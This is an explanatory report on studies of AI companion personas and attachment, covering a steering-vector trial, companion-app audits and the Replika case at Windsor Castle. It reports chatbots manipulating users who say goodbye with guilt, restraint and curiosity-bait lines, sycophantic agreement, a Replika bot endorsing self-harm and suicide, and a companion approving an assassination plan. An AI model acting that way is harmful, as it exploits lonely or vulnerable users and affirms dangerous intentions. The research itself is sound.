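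## A month-long trial of friendlier and colder versions of one model

The experiments on warmth and trust lasted minutes, which is too short for anyone to become attached to a chatbot. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk with a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Everyone used Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which the researchers made friendlier for some people and colder for others. No other trial has come as close to testing how a persona affects attachment while capability stays fixed.

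The model was far behind the frontier even in 2025. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter model on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a seventieth of the estimate for Grok-3-beta.

### How a steering vector works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which the researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model is running:

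new activations = activations + λ × v

Here v is the vector and λ is its strength. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At λ = +1 it becomes much friendlier, and at λ = −1 much colder. Researchers can set λ to any value in between to get intermediate levels of friendliness.

To find v, Kirk and colleagues had language models write thousands of pairs of replies, one friendly and one detached. The friendly replies joked, expressed emotions, described experiences of the AI's own and showed interest in a lasting bond. For any reply r, let

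G(r) = log P(r with the vector) − log P(r without it).

Training adjusted the vector v so that adding it would raise G(friendly) − G(detached) and subtracting it would lower that difference. The model's own parameters did not change. The researchers compared 32 candidates and chose a vector for the model's 31st layer.

Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can get a model to abandon them. In one test, simulated users asked the AI to change its manner halfway through the conversation, for example to act more like a tool. Models given their persona by instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point friendliness scale, while steered models shifted by less than 0.25.

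### What changed besides friendliness

The researchers ran the steered model on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and safety. Between λ = −1 and λ = +1, most scores stayed within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model's. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the versions steered to be friendlier as friendlier but no less coherent. Capability therefore stayed nearly constant, unlike in the models that lost accuracy after warmth training.

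The friendlier versions were also more sycophantic. The model's average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of λ. People with a friendlier version therefore also got more agreement, along with claims of feelings and personal experience. The trial can't show which of these mattered most, but companion apps tend to combine them too, so the mixture is at least realistic.

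### Effects on attachment and beliefs

The researchers randomly assigned each participant a strength (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), a type of conversation, and a version with or without memory. Each strength had about 400 participants. Half the participants discussed emotional and personal topics, such as health or relationships, and half debated UK policies with an AI that argued in favour. Half had the version with memory, which received summaries of their earlier conversations. Conversations lasted five to ten minutes.

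A separate sample of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. In the month-long trial, 91% of those who started finished, and dropout did not depend on the version. Higher dropout among people with the colder versions would have made the comparison much harder to trust.

The table compares the average of the two friendlier versions with the average of the two colder ones. All scales run from 0 to 100.

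| Outcome | Friendlier minus colder |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Feeling understood by the AI and connected to it | +10.3 |
| Finding the AI engaging | +7.4 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Liking the AI | +5.4 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |
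| Relying on the AI for advice and problems | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Finding the AI helpful | +0.2 |

Every difference except the last is statistically significant. Most are modest, and the average participant still saw the AI more as a tool than a friend. But participants were paid to have brief daily chats, and Chai's users have reportedly spent far longer in a single session.

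The researchers' main measure of attachment is the sadness item, which they call separation distress. They also tried to measure attachment through behaviour, by telling participants at the end of the trial that the servers would be shut down and letting them either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so participants who stayed to say goodbye weren't paid for the extra time. 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single conversation. But friendlier versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than colder ones, partly because the coldest version got a surprising number. The behavioural evidence for an effect of friendliness is therefore weaker than the questionnaire evidence.

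The change in beliefs about consciousness is a clear case of a model influencing people through its manner. Nobody had instructed the model to argue that AI is conscious, but the friendlier versions expressed emotions and described experiences, which some participants may have taken as evidence. A single conversation had no detectable effect on whether people believed a month later that AI really is conscious.

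For some outcomes, the topic of conversation mattered about as much as the persona. Compared with debating politics, talking about emotional matters raised reliance by 8.6 points, three times the effect of friendliness. It also raised the intention to seek AI companionship by 7.5 points. A developer could presumably increase attachment just by having a character ask more personal questions.

Memory made little difference to most outcomes, even though people clearly noticed it. *Tailored to you* (2026) also found that a chatbot with memory seemed no friendlier, kinder or more pleasant over five sessions than one without. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people whose AI had no memory rated the friendlier versions 13 points higher for seeming to remember them. ELIZA's therapist persona had a similar advantage.

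### Why moderate friendliness had the strongest effect

People found the version at λ = 0.5 the most engaging, felt the most attached to it and were the most likely to see it as a friend. At λ = 1, all of these effects were smaller. For most outcomes the researchers fitted a curve of the form

outcome = a + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³

and found that b₁ was positive while b₂ and b₃ were negative. Between λ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the positive term doubles, but the squared term grows fourfold and the cubed term eightfold. The negative terms therefore catch up, and the curve turns down.

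Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. People may like a friendly AI until it claims a childhood or a broken heart, which they know it can't have had. Garbled replies are an unlikely explanation, since raters in the preliminary study found the friendliest versions coherent.

*CompanionSim* (2026) offers some support. Its 628 American participants rated chatbots instructed to behave like companions as slightly less likable than other chatbots, and trusted them less. The effects were significant among women but not among men or the younger half of the sample, so the most appealing level of friendliness may differ between people.

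The trial tested only five strengths, so the peak could lie anywhere between the ordinary model and the friendliest version. Commercial models may already be close to the peak. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on a ten-point scale for how much they tried to build a relationship with the user, and the average rose by almost one point a year. The median model from 2025 was about as friendly as the steered Llama at λ = 0.28.

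The version that people rated most highly also created the most attachment. A company that adjusted its model's tone until ratings stopped rising would therefore end up close to that version, even if it didn't intend to make anyone attached.

### Wanting more and liking less

Research on addiction distinguishes liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to repeat it. The two usually occur together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes while barely enjoying them. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same gap between liking and wanting over the four weeks.

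In the first conversation, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the friendlier versions had fallen by 0.17 points per conversation, while those of the colder versions had risen by 0.19, so more than half of the narrowing came from higher ratings of the colder versions. Developers often train models on ratings of single conversations, where a friendly model has its greatest advantage.

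Separation distress, by contrast, rose by about 1.9 points a week across the trial, plus another 0.6 points a week for each unit of λ. λ averaged +0.75 for the friendlier versions and −0.75 for the colder ones, so the gap in distress between them grew by about 0.9 points a week, or 2.7 points from the first week to the last. People also felt less and less understood by the AI, and this decline was slightly faster with the friendlier versions.

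The evidence that wanting rose is weaker than the evidence that liking fell. Distress grew more with friendlier versions, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). Most of the overall rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose a daily routine and a source of income as well as the AI. That could explain why distress rose with every version, though not why it was higher with the friendlier ones. Sadness at a goodbye is also only a rough measure of wanting.

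The intention to seek AI companionship is closer to what "wanting" means. This intention was 5.8 points higher after a month with a friendlier version, but a single conversation had no detectable effect on it a month later. Repeated contact seems necessary, which would explain why short experiments find so little effect.

### One extra person in 23

The researchers also sorted participants by whether their own liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month.

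| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They call the bottom-left group, who wanted the AI more while liking it less, a dependency pattern. To express how much friendliness raised the risk of it, they used a measure from epidemiology called the number needed to harm:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with friendlier versions − risk with colder versions)

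For every 23 people given a friendlier version instead of a colder one, one more showed the pattern, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. Together with the published odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 21% of people with a colder version showed the pattern, compared with 25% of those with a friendlier one.

The number is uncertain. Kirk and colleagues tested only for an increase, and the p-value of 0.025 implies a 95% interval from no difference to about 9 percentage points, or one person in 12. The evidence is stronger for people who had emotional conversations with a friendlier version, the combination closest to a companion app. One more person in 11 showed the pattern in this group than among people who debated politics with a colder version (p = 0.002).

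"Dependency" is a strong word for this, because the method involves no clinical diagnosis and counts only the direction of each trend. Someone whose enthusiasm faded a little and whose sadness grew a little belongs to the group. Distress rose for about two-thirds of all participants, and the friendlier versions started with higher ratings, which left more room for a fall. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots, which concluded that the studies did not demonstrate either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The extra person in 23 shows a possible early sign of dependence, and nobody knows how often it leads to anything worse.

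### Mood, health and loneliness

People's mood immediately after a conversation improved by 2.5 points more with friendlier versions than with colder ones, but this benefit shrank over the month. The friendlier versions did not lead to better emotional or social health. The difference in emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being, was 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others, was 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10).

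These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but very small average effects within a month, whether good or bad. They provide little evidence about people who are already unwell, since the sample represented the general population. The researchers also held weekly debriefings and included a button for reporting harm in every conversation, protections that apps often lack.

The trial had no group that went without AI for the month, so it can't show whether talking to a chatbot is good or bad for people. Another trial found some evidence of harm. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The longer break made people slightly less lonely, and they spent more time with others in person. Most of them had used AI mainly for practical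 tasks and said they asked other people for help instead. An AI could therefore increase loneliness by being useful, even without being charming. If so, a more capable assistant might do more harm, because people would have fewer reasons to ask a colleague or a neighbour.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

A trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that the chatbot's manner had less effect. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Participants used text, a neutral ChatGPT voice or a more engaging one, and discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

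In the paper's October 2025 revision, neither the mode nor the topic had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use of AI. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whichever version they had. That could mean that heavy use is harmful, or that lonely or dependent people use it more.

In both trials, a friendlier manner had no clear effect on loneliness within a month. Their results on dependence seem to differ, possibly for several reasons. An expressive voice may be a weaker change than a steering vector, which changes what the AI says as well as how it sounds. The OpenAI trial also had only about 330 people in each mode, while the main comparison in the steering trial had about 800 on each side. The OpenAI trial's final sample was under 40% of the 2,539 people who enrolled, because the researchers left out those who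 skipped tasks or rarely used the chatbot. People who found their version dull may well be missing from the results.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same trial, did find a change in whom participants would want to talk to about personal issues. Over the month, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 points among people assigned personal topics and by 9.5 points among those who chose their own topics, but did not rise among those assigned impersonal topics. This fits the steering trial, where emotional conversations increased people's intention to seek AI companionship.

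The shift was larger among people whose chatbot more often validated their feelings, expressed affection or showed empathy. But a chatbot has more chances to do these things when people confide in it, and those people may already be becoming more open to talking to an AI.

### Varying agreement, and varying the model

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of agreement separately from tone in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal dilemmas over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to have no conversations. All three versions had the same instructions about tone and differed only in how they responded to the user's views.

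The gap between people's inclination to ask the AI for advice and their inclination to ask friends and family was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. People who used the sycophantic version were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. As in the steering trial, the version made no difference to emotional well-being.

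Agreement alone can evidently produce some of the effects that Kirk and colleagues found with friendliness and agreement combined. But people felt more understood by the sycophantic AI as the weeks passed, whereas in the steering trial they felt less understood, perhaps because everyone in the later trial brought a personal dilemma, while half the participants in the earlier one argued about policy.

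All of these month-long comparisons used one model at a time. Shi and colleagues also ran two short experiments with the same empathetic instructions, the first with GPT-4o and the second with the much newer Claude Opus 4.6. After five minutes with an AI, 70.1% of people said they would choose an AI over a human stranger the next time they wanted to share an emotional experience, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a person. But they ran the experiments about six months apart and pooled the results, so these figures don't show whether the more capable model had a larger effect. The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues did vary both the model and the type of conversation, but each participant had only one conversation. No trial lasting several weeks appears to have varied both the model and its friendliness.

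Without a trial that varies both persona and capability, nobody can say which matters more for attachment. Kirk and colleagues measured the effect of changing persona (P) at a single level of capability (C), which is d + eC in the equation from the first section. They could not estimate b, the effect of capability on its own, or separate d from e, the interaction between persona and capability. A frontier model with the same vector might have created far more attachment, or no more.

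The results of Kirk and colleagues put an upper limit on the capability needed for the effects they found, since an open-weight model from 2024 was enough to produce them. A cap on pre-training compute at a tenth of Grok-3-beta's would have easily allowed that model, and a cap at a hundredth would have only just excluded it. We don't know whether a much smaller model would produce the same effects, but this would be easy to test because they also trained steering vectors for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which they didn't use in the trial.

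They also tested whether the AI could change participants' moral judgements or persuade them to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, and planned to publish those results separately. The results could show whether people who have grown attached to an AI are easier for it to persuade.

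## Companion apps: farewell messages, loneliness and well-being

Companies that sell companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertisements and in-app purchases, so they have a reason to keep people talking. The researchers who ran the month-long trial had no such reason once each day's conversation was over. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites figures of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 in July 2025. Researchers can rarely see which models these apps use, but they can record what the apps do and how people react.

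### How six apps replied to a goodbye

A team at Harvard Business School tested how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They held 200 short conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges, they sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and saved the reply. Two people independently judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative and sorted the manipulative ones into six categories.

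| Category | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 13% |
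| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on as if the user had said nothing | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics.

PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies (59%), followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). Flourish, an app for mental health and well-being, had none.

The team's overall figure is 37.4%, or 374 of the 1,000 replies from the first five apps. Including Flourish, it is 31% of 1,200 replies. Some reports give 43%, but the counts for the individual apps don't add up to that.

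### Why people stayed

The team then ran three experiments, with analysis plans registered in advance. In the first, 1,161 Americans chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion based on OpenAI's GPT-4, before the researchers told them to say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative lines taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. They didn't know they would earn a small bonus for staying.

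In the last experiment, 1,137 different people each read one of the same farewell messages in a fictional conversation and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table combines results from both experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time in the chat | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
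| Restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative lines kept people longer than the polite one. The team's summary gives the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement, but that ratio is so large because people who got a polite goodbye sent almost nothing afterwards. The most effective line added less than a minute and a half to the conversation.

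Participants rated how angry, curious, guilty or entertained they had felt when they read the reply, and the researchers tested which of these feelings could account for the extra engagement. Enjoyment and guilt accounted for none of it. Curiosity accounted for some of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out line. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words after every manipulative line, but not for the extra time, which fits people typing a quick retort and leaving. One participant, for example, answered the restraint line with "weirdo..."

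A second experiment, with 1,160 people, supports this account. The fear-of-missing-out line raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale but did not change enjoyment. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it required very little rapport.

Curiosity probably isn't the whole explanation, though. In that second experiment, curiosity accounted for only an estimated 6 or 7 extra seconds, while the same line had added 82 seconds in the first. Participants also rated their feelings after the chat, so those who had stayed may have concluded that they had been curious. People may simply have waited because Jessie had announced another message. Many were just being polite, like the participant who reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". Among 250 participants who kept writing after a manipulative goodbye, 43% replied courteously and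 75% repeated that they were leaving.

Participants in the first experiment also hadn't decided to leave themselves. The researchers ended the session and had them pick a goodbye from a list. People might be harder to keep talking if they have a train to catch, or easier if they have talked to the same character every night for a year, in which case guilt might play a larger part.

### Which goodbyes provoked distrust

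Lines that used restraint or emotional neglect harmed the imaginary company most. People who read them were more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and hold the company liable. The fear-of-missing-out line had none of these effects, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that tested these lines on its users would therefore find that the most effective tactic was also among the least harmful to the company.

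But the replies in the audit don't suggest that anyone had run that test. Fear of missing out made up only 16% of the manipulative replies, while premature exit, one of the weakest tactics, was the most common. Of the five apps that used manipulative goodbyes, Chai used them least often, although it has trained its system to prolong conversations. This comparison is a little uncertain because the team reached Chai through a programming interface, where replies may differ from those in the app. Still, much of the clinginess may come from models imitating romantic fiction, in which lovers seldom part with a casual goodbye.

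### Design or an undisclosed model?

The Harvard team takes Flourish as evidence that an app's purpose shapes its behaviour. None of Flourish's 200 replies were manipulative, so its true rate of manipulation is probably below about 1.5%. Its developers may have achieved this by writing careful instructions, training the model differently or picking a more capable model that follows instructions better. Outsiders don't know which model each app used, so they can't rule out capability as part of the explanation.

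Another complication is that the researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI. A platform whose users like characters who act like jealous lovers would score badly even if the company had never considered how characters respond to goodbyes. The cause would still be persona rather than capability, but the company would share responsibility with the people who wrote the characters.

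Weak reasoning doesn't convincingly explain the manipulative replies. A model that failed to follow the conversation might continue as if the user hadn't said goodbye, but only 3% of the manipulative replies did that, and the rest responded to the user's leaving.

The first experiment is much better evidence than the audit that design matters. Everyone talked with the same GPT-4 companion, and the groups initially differed only in a single sentence that the researchers had written into the program. ELIZA could have sent that sentence after matching the words "heading off". The experiment therefore shows that a developer can change how people behave without changing the model. It doesn't show that a very weak chatbot would have kept people as long, because GPT-4 supplied the conversation before and after that sentence.

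How often people say goodbye also limits the effect. In the team's data from three apps, nearly a quarter of users said goodbye before leaving. The rest presumably just closed the app, so the character had no farewell to object to.

### Diaries, levels and daily rewards

Goodbyes are a small part of how companion apps hold attention. Rauh and colleagues examined the whole of five popular apps that focus on simulated relationships: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025, one researcher followed a script through each app, first as a new user and later as a paying subscriber. For the later stages, two researchers independently recorded every problem they saw.

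They looked for dark patterns, meaning interface designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. They also noted where the app presented a character as having a body, feelings or a past.

| App | Misleading, hidden or delayed information | Skewed or restricted choices | Humanlike presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 19 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 18 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 25 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 58 |
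| Replika | 26 | 24 | 51 |

These counts don't measure harm, and an app with more screens offers more places to find examples. But they help separate the persona from the model. Of the 171 examples of humanlike presentation, 67 came from the interface and 84 from model-generated text or images. The researchers couldn't determine the source of the other 20. So at least 39% of the examples required no language model.

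Replika has a diary in which the character records what it did and thought while the user was away. Its avatar stands in the background of the subscription screen and acts pleased when the user buys something for it. Paradot awards relationship points, and its profiles list a job and a home city, as on a dating site. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and made it hard to tell whether a message came from another user or an AI character.

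Some companion app features have little to do with charm. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users virtual money for opening the app each day, and Linky has slot-machine games. If people return for these rewards, a high retention rate is not good evidence that they are attached to a character.

Rauh and colleagues also told each character that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Replika's asked why the user wanted to cancel their chats. Paradot's sent only a portrait of itself with a blank expression, which is hard to classify as emotional pressure. One message per app is too few to show how often apps apply such pressure, but the replies suggest that the Harvard team's findings extend beyond the six apps it tested.

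The underlying models seemed poor. Rauh and colleagues judged the text and images "far from state of the art", although they did not test the models systematically. One character switched between the first and third person and wrote the user's lines as well as its own. The apps were the most widely used of their kind, so a companion evidently doesn't need a leading model to attract a large audience.

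Users do notice the weaknesses, however. One reviewer complained that HiWaifu "lost track of the conversation". Paradot promises subscribers a companion that is "smarter, more emotionally aware", and Chai has moved to larger models, which suggests that both companies think customers care about intelligence. A better model may make a companion more attractive, even though a mediocre one is enough to build a business on.

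### Grief after updates

If people become attached to a persona, changing it should upset them even when the app still works. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a test of this by Harvard Business School professor Julian De Freitas, who also worked on the farewell study, and his colleagues. They analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and after a major update to each.

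In February 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, some of whom experienced it as a romantic rejection. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38%. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than its predecessor, and the share of negative posts about ChatGPT rose from 20% to 33%.

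The increase alone is weak evidence of grief, because customers complain whenever a product gets worse. Stronger evidence comes from the posts themselves, in which users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed this kind of loss, roughly 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". Such terms don't establish a diagnosis, and people who post about a chatbot on Reddit are probably keener users than most.

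Negative posts rose by 25 points for Replika, which sells relationships, and by 13 points for ChatGPT, which OpenAI presents as a general assistant. The gap may partly reflect the strength of users' bonds, but it can't be attributed to that alone, because Replika removed a feature overnight while OpenAI had announced GPT-5 ahead of time.

Both updates changed the persona, but only ChatGPT's moved to a new generation of model. Replika's users were upset about losing a kind of conversation, not about a decline in reasoning. This is evidence that the influence depends on design, though it covers only people who were already devoted to the product. De Freitas suspects that the reactions reflect both the apps' design and differences between people, such as having fewer friends offline.

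Similar reactions have followed other changes. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) cites an analysis of 30 disruptions on several platforms, which found that expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts in Reddit posts rose immediately afterwards. The paper proposes that users can absorb small changes into their idea of who the companion is, but are more likely to conclude that the companion they knew has disappeared when an update alters several of the traits by which they recognise it. If this hypothesis is right, the sense of loss depends on which traits change, and a large technical upgrade that preserved the traits users recognise might draw little protest.

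Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, add that people's reactions to losing a companion depend on whom they hold responsible, whether they think the loss is final and how human the companion seemed. They found no platform that had designed a way for such relationships to end. They also expect more endings as new laws lead companies to withdraw or restrict companions. These laws could therefore hurt some of the users they are meant to protect, at least if companies apply them overnight.

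### Relief from loneliness

There is also evidence in favour of companion apps. De Freitas and colleagues have reported that AI companions reduce loneliness, and Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I Psychological Impacts* describes the relief found in such research as on a par with that from interacting with another person. People who are alone late at night often have no one else to talk to.

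This result is less impressive if the other person was a stranger, since talking to a stranger is a much easier standard to match than talking to a close friend. Someone who feels relief after a conversation may also still be just as lonely a month later. The two month-long trials compared one version of a chatbot with another, so they don't show whether an AI companion is better than no company at all.

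Relief doesn't seem to require a leading model either. Scientific American describes an analysis of posts about Replika, which launched in 2017, before sophisticated language models were available. Many users praised the app for supporting them with mental health conditions and making them feel less alone. Some said their companion was better than real friends because it listened and didn't judge.

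The same analysis found that when one user asked Replika whether they should hurt themselves, it said they should. It also agreed with another user that their suicide would be a good thing. A model that agrees with everything can seem like a good listener, but it can endanger users who ask about self-harm. As with Chai, the remedy didn't have to be a more capable model. Replika's developer said in 2023 that it had fine-tuned its models to respond more safely.

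### Confiding in a chatbot and feeling worse

Research on people who already use companions is less encouraging. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) reports on a study by Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. They surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, where people create characters and talk with them. The survey covered motives, frequency of use, friends and family, and willingness to share sensitive information, and included a standard well-being questionnaire. Of these users, 244 also donated their chats.

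People's stated motives were a poor guide to how they used the app. Just under 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but more than half described their chatbot with terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and over 80% of the donated chat sessions centered on emotional and social support. A company or regulator that counted only users who say they want companionship would miss most of those who treat the chatbot as a companion.

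Overall, heavier users had higher well-being, but among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, intense use went with lower well-being, most strongly if companionship was their main motive. People who were more willing to tell the chatbot about sensitive matters also had lower well-being. This surprised the researchers, because people usually benefit from opening up to one another.

Zhang and Zhao suggest that a chatbot can't confide in return as a person can, and may respond badly to emotional subjects. They also point to apps that keep conversations going no matter what. Zhang compares AI companionship to a "social snack" that satisfies people briefly without nourishing them.

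A survey taken once can't show that the chatbot lowered anyone's well-being, because low well-being could also lead people to confide in it. People who feel bad have more to confide, and those with few friends have more reason to confide in software. Diyi Yang, whose laboratory did the research, told Stanford that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI", which is a stronger claim than the survey supports.

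A correlation of this kind could appear even if the chatbot helped. Suppose one person starts with a well-being score of 40, tells a character about a divorce and rises to 45. Another starts at 70, chats about a fantasy story and stays at 70. In a survey taken afterwards, the person who confided would score 25 points lower, even though the conversation had helped them.

Companion use and loneliness could also influence each other. Zhang and Zhao describe a vicious circle, in which people with few friends turn to a companion, see other people less and become lonelier. To test this, researchers would have to measure the same people repeatedly or assign some of them at random to use a companion. The trial of a two-week break from AI assistants doesn't answer the question, because the use it studied was mostly practical.

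The survey also doesn't separate capability from design, because everyone used the same platform and people chose their own characters. If confiding in a chatbot does make some people lonelier, the cause could be a persona that encourages confession, a model too weak to respond well, or the hours spent away from other people. Zhang and Zhao are now trying to find out which features matter.

### Attachment, addiction or something else

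Researchers disagree about what to call these bonds. De Freitas calls them attachment, and told Boles that attachment "is not problematic per se", since it can give people security and make them more resilient. He thinks the danger is that it leaves them exposed to whatever the company does next. Other researchers call them addiction. Rauh and colleagues cite work that distinguishes three types of chatbot addiction, one centred on a companion and another on escapist roleplay.

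The review that Dolan reported on, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in 2026, found that neither label was established. In psychology, attachment means trying to stay close to a particular figure, turning to it for comfort, feeling safer exploring the world because of it and protesting when separated from it. The research on companion apps contains hints of most of these. The Character.AI users sought comfort, and the Replika users protested a loss. But these hints are mostly self-reported and come from different people on different apps, and nobody has shown the full pattern in the same users over time.

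Evidence of addiction is weaker. Addicted people typically lose control over a habit and continue despite serious harm. Staying in a chat for another minute without enjoying it only slightly resembles this, especially when many people stayed to be polite. Heavy use isn't enough evidence either, because heavier users in the Character.AI survey were doing slightly better on average before the researchers adjusted for their circumstances, but not after.

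The choice of word affects how we judge restrictions on access. Restricting access is a natural remedy if the bond is mainly an addiction, even if users object. But if the bond is closer to attachment, a sudden restriction is a separation, and the grief that followed Replika's update is a foreseeable result.

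## Deaths and crimes linked to Replika, Character.AI and Meta personas

The gravest accusations against companion apps rest on individual cases, such as the death of the Belgian man who used Chai, rather than on surveys and forum posts about many users. Three other cases are unusually well documented. A judge reviewed a young man's conversations with a Replika character before sentencing him for trying to attack Queen Elizabeth II. A mother's lawsuit against Character.AI led to a detailed court ruling. A family gave Reuters the transcript of a retired chef's conversation with a character created by Meta.

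### The Replika user at Windsor Castle

On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer found 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle, wearing a metal mask and holding a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, one of them under the Treason Act. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) describes the history of the plan and Chail's exchanges with Sarai, the companion he had created on Replika.

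| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | Chail forms the plan, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre by British troops |
| February to April | He applies to the armed forces and the defence ministry's police, partly to get close to the royal family |
| 9 November | He buys the crossbow |
| 2 December | He joins Replika and creates Sarai |
| 5 December | He tells Sarai that he is an assassin and asks if it still loves him |
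| 11 December | He says he will probably die, and Sarai replies that his purpose is to live |
| 17 December | He names the Queen as his target |
| 22 December | He asks if he can act sooner than planned, Sarai reassures him, and he books a train to Windsor |
| 24 December | He says he will die the next day, and Sarai replies that it would never let that happen but agrees they will be united in death |

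Some of Sarai's replies were encouraging. When Chail wrote that he was an assassin, Sarai replied "I'm impressed", according to VICE's *Man who tried to kill Queen with crossbow encouraged by AI chatbot*. When he wrote about killing the Queen, it replied "that's very wise", according to Charles's *‘Assassin’ Encouraged By AI Chatbot To Kill Queen With Crossbow*. The prosecutor told the court that the plan was Chail's own and that Sarai was supporting him, or was "certainly not suggesting it was a bad plan".

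Replika's design encouraged this kind of loyalty. The app's slogan ended "Always on your side", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The app also offered erotic role-play, and a week after Chail joined, Sarai suggested a romantic version. On 18 December he asked whether Sarai loved him only because of its programming. It answered that it was "a robot through and through", but the next day it told him their love was real.

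The sentencing remarks don't name the model. The conversations ended eleven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the model was almost certainly weaker than GPT-3.5. Sarai's replies were also inconsistent. Within two weeks, it told Chail to live, approved of his plan and agreed to meet him after death. A model that mostly affirmed whatever the user had just written would produce replies like these.

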